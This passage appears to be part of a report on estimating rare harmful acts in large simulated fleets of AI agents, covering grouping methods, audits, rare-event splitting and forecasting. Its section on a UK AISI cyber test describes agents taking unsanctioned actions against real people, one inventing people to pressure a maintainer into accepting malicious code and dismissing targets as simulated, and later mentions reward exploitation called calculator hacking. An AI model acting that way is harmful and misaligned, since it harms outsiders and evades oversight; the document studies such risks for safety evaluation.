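The error depends heavily on which traits define the groups. Xu and colleagues tried other ways of dividing the 50 agents into the same number of groups and measured the average error at the end of the run. It was 0.14 with all four traits and 0.34 with random groups. Grouping by the agents' own state alone (0.68) or by network position alone (0.58) was worse than random. This may be because random groups mix agents of every kind, so their errors partly cancel, whereas agents grouped by opinion alone move together as large blocs. These results come from a single small simulation, but an operator who plans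 to group AI agents by job description could easily include random groups as a check.

The tolerances let the modeller give up some accuracy to make fewer calls. In the 50-agent simulation, some of the settings that made the fewest calls lost much of their correlation with the full run. Larger simulations, with up to 10,000 agents, still followed their full runs. But when Xu and colleagues compared the method with a real discussion on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, the opinions simulated with clustering alone drifted from the recorded ones in later rounds. They corrected much of the drift by placing messages from each agent's most influential contacts first in the prompt. This change is meant to make the agents behave more realistically, and it saves hardly any calls.

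Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of one step. It assumes that agents with similar traits have similar probabilities of giving each reply, so the representative's probabilities are close to those of the rest of its cluster. But TopoSim copies the representative's actual reply to the whole cluster. Suppose that 20 agents in a cluster each have a 10% chance of changing their opinion. The error that the bound limits is then zero. An individual-level model shows two changes on average, while TopoSim shows no changes 90% of the time and 20 changes the other 10%.

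Zheng and colleagues later adapted both Light Society and TopoSim for a comparison with their own method, and report a smaller error with theirs.

### An ordinary agent that does something unusual

The table shows what happens if a modeller treats 100 hypothetical refund agents as one archetype with three new queries per step, as one entry in a lookup table, or as one TopoSim cluster. The agents have the same instructions, position in the network and recent messages, and each has a 1% chance of paying the wrong customer at every step.

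| Design | Most steps | Other steps | Long-run average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual-level model | 0 to 3 wrong payments | 4 or more, in 2% of steps | 1 |
| Archetype, three queries | none, in 97% of steps | usually about 33 | 1 |
| Lookup table | none | none | 0 |
| TopoSim cluster | none, in 99% of steps | 100 | 1 |

The archetype and cluster methods preserve the average but get the timing and size of incidents wrong. The lookup table method omits the act entirely, and running it for longer doesn't help.

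Now suppose that the wrong payments have a different cause. One agent has a misleading note in its memory and pays the wrong customer at every step, while the other 99 never do. The true average is still one wrong payment per step, but none of the designs is likely to show it. The archetype's prompt doesn't contain the note, so the estimated probability of a wrong payment is zero. The lookup table has no place for the note. TopoSim can include an agent's memory in the prompt, but it doesn't use memory to form clusters, so it puts this agent with the others. If it chooses the representative at random, it has a 99% chance of missing the note and a 1% chance of making all 100 agents pay the wrong customer.

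A modeller who knows about the note can correct for it by adding it to the list of traits. This puts the agent in a group of its own and takes only one more query, or three with archetypes. An operator can search the instances' stored notes for differences before forming the groups, which nobody could do with the private habits of New Yorkers. The search may still miss a note that looks harmless and has an effect only when a certain request arrives.

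Deployed agents raise a further difficulty, because all of these tests gave the simulated agents a short list of possible answers. A simulation can easily copy a "yes" or an opinion from one agent to another, but a $40 payment to a particular account makes no sense for an agent handling someone else's request. The modeller first has to reduce the payment to a category, such as "paid the wrong customer", and then work out what that would mean for each of the other agents. If the only categories are "granted" and "refused", a payment to the wrong account counts as an ordinary refund even when the simulation queries the agent that made it.

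## Can the error be corrected while the simulation runs?

A simulation that copies one agent's answers to other agents can check some of the copies while it runs by querying a few of the agents that received them. Zheng and colleagues built Adaptive Prototype Simulation (APS) around these checks.

The agents are simulated survey respondents with 19 traits, such as age, income and trust in other people. In the main test, they follow news of a chemical attack on a subway over eight rounds. In each round, an agent sees the previous answers of ten neighbours in a fixed social network, then picks one of five attitudes to the government's response, from full support to complete distrust.

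### One round of APS

Before the first round, the program sets aside the agents with the most unusual traits and sorts the rest into strata, which are groups with similar traits. Every round then has the same steps:

1. The program picks prototypes in each stratum and queries the language model for them. It also queries every agent it set aside.
2. Each remaining agent receives a blend of the answers of its five nearest prototypes in the stratum, with closer prototypes counting for more.
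3. The program picks a random sample of the agents that received a blend and asks the language model what each of them would have answered. These queries are the shadow audits.
4. The program uses the differences between the blends and the audited answers to correct the reported totals, and to decide where to put prototypes in the next round.

A stratum's share of the prototypes is proportional to its size times the square root of a risk score, so if two strata are the same size and one has four times the risk score, it gets twice as many prototypes. The score rises when audited answers often differ from the blends, when prototypes are far from the agents they represent, and when the blends miss rare answers. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with 3,000 agents, this rule beat a fixed allocation at all six budgets. At the smallest budget, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the full reference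 run was 0.021, compared with 0.064 for the fixed allocation.

### The correction formula

Take one possible answer, or one act. Write h_i for its share in agent i's blend, and ψ_i for the probability that agent i receives an audit. If the audit finds that the agent gives this answer, z_i is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The corrected number of agents giving the answer is

(sum of h_i over all agents) + (sum of (z_i − h_i) / ψ_i over the audited agents)

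For an agent that the program queried directly as a prototype or outlier, h_i is simply 0 or 1.

Suppose the prototypes predict that none of 1,000 agents will delete a customer's records, so every h_i is 0. Each agent has a 0.05 chance of an audit, which gives about 50 audits. If one of them finds a deletion, the estimate becomes

0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05 = 20

because each audited agent counts for itself and 19 others. The correction can also lower a total. If every blend had contained a 10% share of deletions, the uncorrected total would be 100. Fifty audits that found no deletions would subtract 50 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 100 and bring it down to zero.

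The corrected total is right on average over all the samples the program might have drawn, however bad the blends are, as long as every agent with a copied answer has a known, non-zero chance of an audit. Bad blends only make the total noisier. Zheng and colleagues show that a method that queries only a small share of the agents needs either some such safeguard or the assumption that similar agents behave alike. Otherwise, two populations could agree on every queried agent and give opposite answers everywhere else, and the method could not tell them apart.

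For a rare act, an estimate that is right on average can be far off in a single run. If 20 of the 1,000 agents delete records, the audits miss all of them 36% of the time, and the estimate is 0. The estimate is 20 in another 38% of cases and at least 40 in the rest. If only one agent deletes records, the estimate is usually 0 and occasionally 20, but never 1. Each audited agent therefore has a weight of 20, much like a super-individual, but this weight affects only the reported total, not the simulation itself.

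The program also replaces negative totals with zero before reporting them, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce bias. Suppose these 1,000 agents are the whole population, and the prototypes wrongly predict that two of them will delete records when none do. Nine times in ten, the audits miss both agents and the estimate stays at 2. Otherwise it falls to −18 if the audits include one of the two agents, or −38 if they include both. These estimates average 0, but setting the negative ones to zero raises the average to 1.8, so the audits remove only about a tenth of the average error.

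### Corrected totals and uncorrected agents

Zheng and colleagues show that the error in a round is at most the sum of four parts:

- coverage error, because some agents have no prototype close to them;
- propagation bias, because agents can answer differently from the prototypes near them;
- audit error, because a limited number of audits gives a noisy correction;
- context mismatch, because the agents' prompts contain a different history from the one in the full reference run.

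The audits are meant to remove propagation bias from the totals. They don't directly reduce context mismatch, because the program never writes an audited answer into the agent's record. In the example, the report shows 20 deletions, but all 1,000 agents enter the next round recorded as having deleted nothing. In a full run with 20 deletions, about 200 neighbours would read about one in their next prompt and some might react, whereas in APS none of them would read about a deletion.

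Writing the audited answer into the record would help very little, because it would correct one agent and the program cannot identify the other 19. The correction estimates how many agents acted, but running a simulation requires knowing which ones did.

The audits improve later rounds indirectly, by moving prototypes to the strata where the blends failed. With 10,000 agents and 12,300 calls, adding the audits reduced the final divergence from 0.075 to 0.019 and raised the share of agents whose stored answer matched the full run from 58% to 66%.

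Zheng and colleagues tested whether context mismatch grows from round to round by comparing every round of a 10,000-agent simulation with a full run. They found no steady growth. The divergence reached 0.094 in the worst round and fell to 0.015 by the end. That is reassuring about the final result, but an estimate of how far distrust of the government rose at its peak might rely on a much less accurate round.

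### Ten million agents

The largest test used 209,900 calls, 381 times fewer than the 80 million in a full run, and took 26.6 hours instead of 9.6 days. The time fell much less than the number of calls because clustering the agents and updating their records took up most of the run.

The table compares the four population sizes. The audit rates follow from the published schedule.

| Agents | Share queried per round | Average chance of an audit per round | Final divergence | Agents with the same final answer |
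|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26% | 1 in 30 | 0.014 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 1 in 120 | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 1 in 480 | 0.062 | 52% |
| 10 million | 0.26% | 1 in 1,900 | 0.094 | 54% |

The good results at 10,000 agents came from querying about a quarter of them in every round. The two largest tests also used a different language model, so the table can't show how much of the increase in divergence comes from querying fewer agents.

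On the usual definition, a divergence of 0.094 means that at least 9% of the population, or more than 900,000 agents, were counted under the wrong answer. Chance in the choice of audits can explain only a little of this, because the program made about 5,200 audits per round, and a random sample of that size normally estimates each answer's share to within a percentage point or two. If the audits worked as described, most of the gap must come from context mismatch, which audits can't correct. This is an inference, since Zheng and colleagues don't report the four parts separately.

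Their adapted versions of Light Society and TopoSim did worse at this scale, with divergences of 0.264 and 0.191. The comparison with Light Society is lopsided, though, because its adapted surrogate received only an agent's traits and the round number, so its output could not depend on the neighbours' answers or the agent's own previous answer.

A fairer test gave nine methods 15,500 calls each for 10,000 agents. APS had the lowest divergence, 0.011. A much simpler method, which samples agents in each stratum and draws the other agents' answers from the resulting distribution, scored 0.016, and a surrogate retrained in every round scored 0.017. APS's lead over these two methods may not be real, because in another 10,000-agent test, an APS run that also scored 0.011 had a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.019. Assigning each stratum its majority answer did much worse, with a divergence of 0.167.

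### Which unusual agents does APS protect?

Zheng and colleagues describe the direct queries to outliers as protection for the tail of the population. These queries keep an outlier's answer from being blended with other agents' answers. In a population of ten million agents, they protect about 5,200, or one in 1,900.

The choice depends entirely on traits. A very old, very devout respondent from an unusual region gets a query every round, even if their answers are always ordinary. An agent with average traits and strange behaviour gets one only if it is a prototype or receives an audit. The refund agent with a misleading note in its memory is such an agent, because the note is not a trait. In a population of ten million, it would have about a 0.4% chance of an audit over eight rounds. Audits give extra coverage to agents whose predicted answer is rare, but this agent's predicted answer is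 ordinary. If an audit did find it, the reported total would rise by about 1,900 wrong payments, although there was only one.

Audits are much better at finding behaviour that many agents share. If 10,000 of the ten million had such a note, about five of them would be audited each round, and the chance of auditing none of the 10,000 would be about 0.5%. The estimate would still typically be off by about 4,400 in either direction.

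In a test with 10,000 agents, 330 of them outliers, querying the outliers directly reduced the divergence from 0.022 to 0.011 with the same number of calls. It also raised the share of correct stored answers from 59.1% to 66.2%, a gain of about 710 agents. That is more than twice the number of outliers, so most of the gain must have come from other agents. Removing the outliers may have made the strata more uniform, or the two runs may have differed for unrelated reasons. Either way, the result doesn't measure how well APS protects unusual agents.

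Rare-state recall would come closer to being one. It is the share of the rare answers found by audits that the blends had also predicted. The program calculates it in every stratum and uses it in the risk score, but Zheng and colleagues report no values for it. The divergence can't replace it, because rare acts barely change the divergence.

Their tests also leave out rare acts that happen by chance, because the language model ran at temperature zero, where it nearly always returns its most likely answer. An agent with a 1% chance of deleting records would practically never delete them in either APS or the full run, so the two would agree perfectly.

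### Splitting a group when its members diverge

APS kept its strata fixed throughout these tests. *Dynamic Agent Compression* (Wendel and Dibble, 2007) describes a program that lets groups form and break up as the simulation runs. The program stores identical agents as a single container with a counter. In the paper's example, agents search for food in a network of places, and agents that have eaten enough and are in the same place share a container. When one gets hungry, the program takes it out and simulates it individually while it wanders. It can later join the container at another place.

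Each member of a container has its own chance to act at every step, so the members do not act as a block. A faster version of the program picks the number of active members in a single draw. The same correction works for super-individuals until an action changes one member of the block. With containers, the changed member leaves the container.

In a test with a million agents, the program ran about ten times as fast as an individual-level model. It lost no detail, because only identical agents shared a container. At most 5% of the agents were outside the containers at any time, but the membership of this group turned over fifteen times, so most agents spent some time outside. With a few hundred agents, the extra bookkeeping made the program slightly slower than the individual-level model. Wendel and Dibble also consider grouping agents that are merely similar, which would save more computing.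 They did not test this approach, which they call a "perilous yet potentially rewarding path".

Language-model agents rarely stay identical for long. Once two refund agents have handled different requests and remember them, they can't share a container without some loss. Unless the modeller already knows the probability of each act, even identical agents each need a separate reply from the model to act independently, so putting 1,000 of them in one container would save memory but no model calls.

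### Switching between coarse and individual models

Another approach simulates most of the population coarsely and switches to individual agents where something important is happening. *A Flexible Approach to Multi-Level Agent-Based Simulation with the Mesoscopic Representation* (Navarro, Corruble and colleagues, 2013) tried this with simulated passengers in a subway station. The program merges passengers who are close together and in a similar state of mind, and separates them again near events the modeller has marked as important. The paper compares complete merging, in which a group becomes one agent, with partial merging, in which its members share their emotions, decisions and plans but keep separate bodies.

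The accuracy measure compares how often passengers used each ticket machine, barrier and other object over time with the same counts from an individual-level run. Complete merging matched 92% to 98% of the use with 100 passengers, but only 75% to 78% with 1,000. A merged group took up no more space than one person, so the crowding disappeared. In the individual-level run, passengers who couldn't get to the machines became nervous and some left the station, but nobody did with complete merging.

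Partial merging kept this behaviour and matched about 99% of the use, but with 1,000 passengers it saved only 2% to 4% of the computing time, compared with more than 70% for complete merging. The average group had between 1.1 and 1.4 members, because passengers had to separate whenever they used a machine. Partial merging was accurate largely because it still simulated almost everyone individually. It saved more in a city of 10,000 agents, most of whom just walked around, but the city results do not include accuracy.

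Switching back to individuals creates another problem, because the program has to recreate details it threw away. In *Towards Adaptive Abstraction in Agent Based Simulation*, Franceschini, Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe (2019) merged simulated cars into traffic jams and released them when the jams broke up. Each released car needed a speed and a destination. If the program had stored only the most common destination in a jam, every car released from it would have driven to the same city. The program instead stored a list of all the destinations in the jam, and one version also stored how many cars were going to each.

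With 400 cars, keeping the full record of every car in a jam reduced the run time from 129 to 92 seconds. Replacing the records with a summary containing the lowest preferred speed in the jam reduced it to 32 seconds, and using the average instead reduced it to 48. The lowest speed also gave more accurate results, because nobody could overtake and the slowest driver held up everyone behind. The right summary therefore depends on how the agents affect one another. A modeller who didn't know that cars couldn't overtake would probably have chosen the average.

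An operator who simulated a fleet coarsely for an hour and then switched to individual instances would have to invent what each one had read and written during that hour. A misleading note written in that time would exist only if the coarse model had recorded it. The program also needs a signal to switch. A growing backlog or a spreading message can provide one in time, but an agent that suddenly deletes records gives no warning.

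### Copying the runs that approach a rare event

Rare-event splitting simulates every agent separately and saves computation by choosing which runs to continue. Suppose a fraudulent payment has to get past four reviewers in turn, and each lets it through one time in ten. It succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably include no successes.

With splitting, the modeller starts 1,000 runs with a weight of 1/1,000 each. About 100 get past the first reviewer. The program replaces each with ten copies, gives every copy a tenth of the weight, and continues with 1,000 runs again. After doing the same at the second and third reviewers, it has 1,000 runs with a weight of one in a million each, and about 100 of them get past the fourth. Their combined weight is 100 / 1,000,000, or one in 10,000, which is the correct probability. The modeller also has about 100 examples of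 how the fraud succeeds.

Weights can leave the estimate unbiased only if the copying follows suitable rules, and *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) analyses only such rules. In a related method, the program repeatedly removes the runs furthest from the event and replaces them with new runs that have come closer to it. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, prove that this method's estimate of the event's probability is unbiased however many runs the program replaces at a time. The proof assumes an idealised case in which the program can draw the replacements from exactly the right distribution.

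*Efficient weighted-ensemble network simulations of the SIS model of epidemics* (Korngut, Vilk and Assaf, 2024) applies splitting to a disease that people can catch again after recovering. Such a disease can persist for a very long time before a chance run of recoveries leaves nobody to pass it on. If everyone has the same number of contacts and a case initially infects 1.3 others, the average time until the disease dies out is roughly e^(0.0316·N) for N people. Every additional hundred people make that time about 24 times as long, so an ordinary simulation soon becomes impractical as the population grows.

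Korngut and colleagues sorted the runs by the number of people infected and kept about 1,000 in each range. They copied runs that approached extinction, dividing each run's weight among its copies, and merged low-weight runs where there were too many. At each step they recorded the total weight of the runs in which the disease died out. If runs with a millionth of the total weight die out per unit of time, the average wait for extinction is a million units. As the population grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the computing time grew in proportion, while the time for ordinary simulation grew exponentially.

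Weights help to reveal rare events in splitting, although they hide them in super-individuals. A super-individual's weight makes an act both rarer and larger, and the rest of the simulated population has to react to it at that size. In splitting, every act keeps its real size because the weight belongs to a whole run. It measures how probable the run's history is, and the program uses it only to count the results. Splitting produces more runs close to the event, each with a smaller weight.

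Splitting only works for events that develop in stages. It could estimate the chance of more than 50 deletions in a day among the million agents by copying the days on which deletions were already piling up. It wouldn't help find a single deletion if the agent does nothing unusual beforehand.

The modeller also has to choose a good measure of progress toward the event. *Conditional-path Monte Carlo for rare stochastic dynamics on networks* (Barthel, Sun and Peng, 2026) points out that ten infected people in a tightly connected group are far more likely to start a large outbreak than ten scattered around the edge of the network. A program that counts only infections treats the two as equally close to an outbreak. A similar count would miss the difference between a harmful instruction that had reached ten coordinators and one that had reached ten isolated instances. Copied runs also share their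 history up to the point of copying, so a thousand successful runs may all descend from a few early ones and show only a few of the ways the event can happen.

Barthel and colleagues propose a method that avoids copying by changing large parts of a run's history at once while preserving the rare outcome. They checked it against exact solutions for small networks. The method requires the rate of every possible change in the system. Epidemic modellers specify these rates at the start, but nobody has them for a language-model agent.

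Splitting itself doesn't need such rates, but the program must be able to save and copy everything in a run, including each instance's memory, files and unread messages. This is possible with a test website but not with a live one. The copies must also sample new replies, because at temperature zero they would mostly repeat one another. Each copy is a full simulation, which makes splitting expensive. Itkin gives a cost of tens of dollars for one run with a thousand agents, so a thousand full-length runs would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

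Copying runs of a grouped simulation instead could save money, but splitting would then estimate how often the grouped simulation produces the event. With a weight of 1,000, for example, it would greatly overestimate how often days have more than 50 deletions, as the grouped simulation does.

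## How often do copies of one model act differently, and can rare acts be forecast?

One instance can represent a thousand others only if they would behave as it does. Copies of one model come closer to this than insects or people do, because they have the same weights, the numbers set during training. Two copies that receive the same text therefore have practically the same probability of giving each possible reply. An operator can measure those probabilities on one copy and apply them to every other copy that receives the same text.

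The replies can still differ, because the software normally picks each one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a request leads a copy to delete a customer's records one time in ten. If 1,000 copies receive it, about 100 will delete records. The odds measured on one copy are a good guide to the odds for the others, but they don't show which copies will delete records.

### How alike are the copies in practice?

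In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language-model agents and with 120 people. Players saw how much a leader had put into a shared pot and whether the leader had chosen that amount, then decided how much to add. Across six versions of the game, the agents' average contributions followed the human averages closely, with a correlation of 0.915. But the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. If that figure compares variances, a sample of five agents would estimate the agents' average at least as precisely as a sample of 100 people would estimate the human average.

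This is a good argument for using a few representatives when only the average matters, but it applies less well to uncommon events. In the same project's simulated classrooms, 1.8% of the pupils who got little attention from the teacher later got a lot, compared with 16.6% in a Chinese survey of real pupils. The simulated rounds and the survey waves cover different lengths of time, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Wang and colleagues advise researchers who study the tails of a distribution to include human participants.

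Those agents were imitating people, which deployed agents don't have to do. But deployed agents differ in their instructions, tools and memories. Each difference changes the text that the model reads, and two copies that read different texts no longer have the same odds of taking a given action.

Copies with the same instructions can also drift apart. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three agents decide in every round whether to draw on a resource that could serve only one of them. In some experiments, all three had the same personality prompt, such as a description of an optimist. The paper measures how differently they acted by

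effective diversity = N² / (sum of ρ_ij² over all i and j)

where ρ_ij is the correlation between the choices of agents i and j, and each agent's correlation with itself is 1. Three agents that always moved together would score 1, and three uncorrelated agents would score 3. The identically prompted agents scored between 2.88 and 2.98.

That is weak evidence about copies, even though it looks like near-independence. The three agents may have run on different models, and in some experiments the program flipped 15% of the choices at random. Players who tossed a coin scored 2.80, so the measure did not distinguish the agents from chance. Mori and Johnson warn that it can also hide very similar behaviour. If two agents each make a request in 90% of rounds, independently, they choose the same action 82% of the time, but their correlation is zero. The three "optimists" overloaded the resource in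 89% of rounds.

A test with three agents also can't rule out correlations that would matter in a fleet. The scores correspond to correlations of about 0.06 to 0.14 in size, which are hard to distinguish from zero in 100 rounds. An average correlation of 0.1 would multiply the variance of the total across 1,000 instances by about 100, according to the variance formula for correlated agents.

Measuring typical variation gives very little information about rare acts. Two fleets of a million agents each might handle ordinary requests identically, while an agent in the first deletes a customer's records once in 10,000 days on average and an agent in the second does so once in 10 million. A test of 1,000 agent-days on each fleet would find no deletions in the first about 90% of the time and almost never find one in the second, so the two would usually look equally uniform. At full scale, the first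 fleet would delete 100 customers' records a day, and the second would delete one customer's records every ten days.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, gave agents based on seven models a cyber security challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

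Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would go from about 4.5% to 14%.

The 8.2% is an average over models that behaved very differently. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs, a rate of 21% (interval 11% to 35%). The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. If every model had a rate of 8.2%, the chance of seeing none in those 44 runs would be only 2%, so using a single representative for all seven models would clearly be a mistake.

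About a fifth of Mythos 5's runs went out of bounds, so a single run would have been a poor representative even of Mythos 5. But the runs that went out of bounds had things in common. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four of them independently used the same technique to expose attack tools to the internet.

The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An average correlation between runs of only 0.01 would make the variance of the count 2.2 times as large and widen the interval to roughly 3% to 18%.

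None of these figures is a deployment rate. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which filter out dangerous behaviour, and the models are not sold in that form. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve it. Some agents went beyond the scope even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. A refund agent works under none of these conditions, and UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

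A follow-up shows how much the situation matters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked, even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though less markedly. An act can therefore be rare across all the work a model does and common in one kind of situation. The rate in a fleet is

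sum over situations of (how often the situation arises × how likely the agent is to act in it)

Tests like these can estimate the second factor for the situation they recreate. The first has to come from the deployment.

### Zero events in n runs

If an act has probability p in each run, n independent runs all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time solves

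(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper 95% limit after n runs without an event. For the five models with 44 clean runs between them, the limit on their average rate is about 7%, so their record is compatible with several unsanctioned runs in every hundred.

This is the same arithmetic as before, where catching an act with probability p took about 3/p queries. After 3,000 simulated days without a deletion, the upper limit for a fleet of a million agents is still 1,000 deletions a day.

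An operator learns less from repeating a few tasks than from running the same number of different tasks. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, the operator knows a lot about those 30 tasks. But if only certain kinds of task lead to deletions, the relevant sample size is 30, and up to a tenth of all tasks could lead to deletions.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A run without a deletion can still be informative, because the model may have come close to deleting something. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this closeness by the elicitation probability, the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour. For one specific reply, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. A test can then find an input with a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unwanted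 reply without a million runs.

Most of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast these, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log( −log p )

Write S(ψ) for the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

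log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then set S = 1/n to find the score that one input in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the tenth riskiest has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest 10^−4, so −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If that continues, it will fall to 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 inputs, a chance of 1 in 460, and to 1.78 for the riskiest of 100,000, a chance of 1 in 60. The operator would have seen no failure in the test but could expect to meet an input this risky among 100,000.

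Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. They used 900 inputs to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A wider set of tests used 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. In these tests, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, though some of those misses may involve probabilities too small to matter. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

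The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and a line fitted to ten points depends a good deal on which inputs were in the test. An agent's actions are also harder to score than a reply. An agent may delete something after fifty steps, using any of many different commands, so there is no single sentence whose probability the operator can look up. Running each task many times would work, but it would require much of the computation that the method was meant to avoid.

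### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify three sources of forecast error. The first is noise from the choice of test inputs, which usually makes the forecast too high. That fits the finding that fewer than half of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The second arises when the true scores follow a curve instead of a line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is rare kinds of input missing from the test, which make the forecast too low.

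On real user prompts, the errors that make forecasts too low outweighed those that make them too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

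Their remedy is to change the model and keep the forecasting method. During training, the program repeatedly splits a set of inputs into a small group and a large one. It fits the line to the small group, measures how badly the line predicts the highest scores in the large group, and adjusts the model to reduce that error. The error could also fall if the model became riskier in a regular way, so the program only allows adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

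In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to reduce risk, and correcting the forecast afterwards, each cut it by less than a factor of 6. In a grid world with rare traps, the new training cut the error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training to perform well did. On the toxic prompts, a version meant to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a median factor of 3.3.

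These tests were small, using language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only someone who can retrain a model can use the method. Its one clear advantage over splitting is that it doesn't deliberately produce many failures in order to count them. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that causing severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. This could happen in tests with open internet access, such as the British runs.

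### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The methods above give little information about how often risky situations arise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, address this with past traffic at OpenAI. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model's deployment. The method also avoids most of the cues a model could use to recognise a test, which matters because Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated.

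The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models. Across 60 combinations of a model and a kind of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes.

The correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. On GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall. Replaying conversations gave the closer forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where rates had changed by at least half, giving the closer forecast in 8 of 11 such cases.

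The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards the model. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as tools that don't behave as they do in production. They estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

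Fleets of agents depend on tools even more than chatbots do. The main forecasts leave out traffic from OpenAI's programming agent Codex and from software that calls the models directly. They also replay only one reply at a time, so they can't show how the consequences of a misleading note build up over a week. In separate experiments on agents, simulating tool responses looked promising. An operator with good logs could try the same with its own instances, and would at least start from the requests they actually receive.

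### From a forecast to a simulated fleet

A population simulation also needs to account for error in the forecast rate. Suppose the forecast for the million agents is one deletion per 100,000 agent-days, or ten a day. Suppose also, borrowing from the record of Jones and colleagues, that there is an 86% chance the true rate is within a factor of ten of the forecast. If errors are equally likely in both directions and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is 0.68 orders of magnitude, and there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between about 0.5 and 210 deletions a day.

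The modeller draws one rate from this distribution at the start of each simulated history and has the agents act independently at that rate throughout. The average over all histories is about 34 deletions a day instead of 10, because the high rates raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. In about 15% of histories, the expected number of deletions exceeds the 50 a day that the response team can repair. With the rate fixed at 10 a day, the team was practically never overloaded.

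The program draws the rate only once per history because the operator has one fleet with one unknown rate. The team will most likely cope for as long as that rate stays the same, but there is a 15% chance that the team will be overloaded on most days. If the program drew a new rate every day, every history would instead have an overloaded day about once a week.

The simulation also has to represent which agents share an input. If one input in 10,000 is the earlier request that makes a copy delete records one time in ten, the average deletion rate is 1 in 100,000. If a million agents each receive a different input every day, there are about ten deletions a day. If they instead work in 1,000 teams of 1,000, and the members of each team share one input a day, there are no deletions on about 90% of days. On the other days, usually one team receives the bad input and about 100 of its members delete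 records. Neither one simulated agent per team nor a million agents with separate inputs would reproduce this pattern. As with the shared trigger described earlier, the program has to draw each shared input once and then simulate each copy's response separately.

### Inputs that the sample does not contain

The forecast fails if deployment includes a rare kind of input that agents respond to differently from everything in the test. In the earlier example with 1,000 test inputs, the fitted line implies roughly one deletion a day for a million agents that each receive one input a day. Suppose one deployed input in 100,000 is of a different kind that makes an agent delete records half the time. The fleet receives ten of these inputs a day, which adds five deletions, but there is a 99% chance that the test contains no inputs of this kind.

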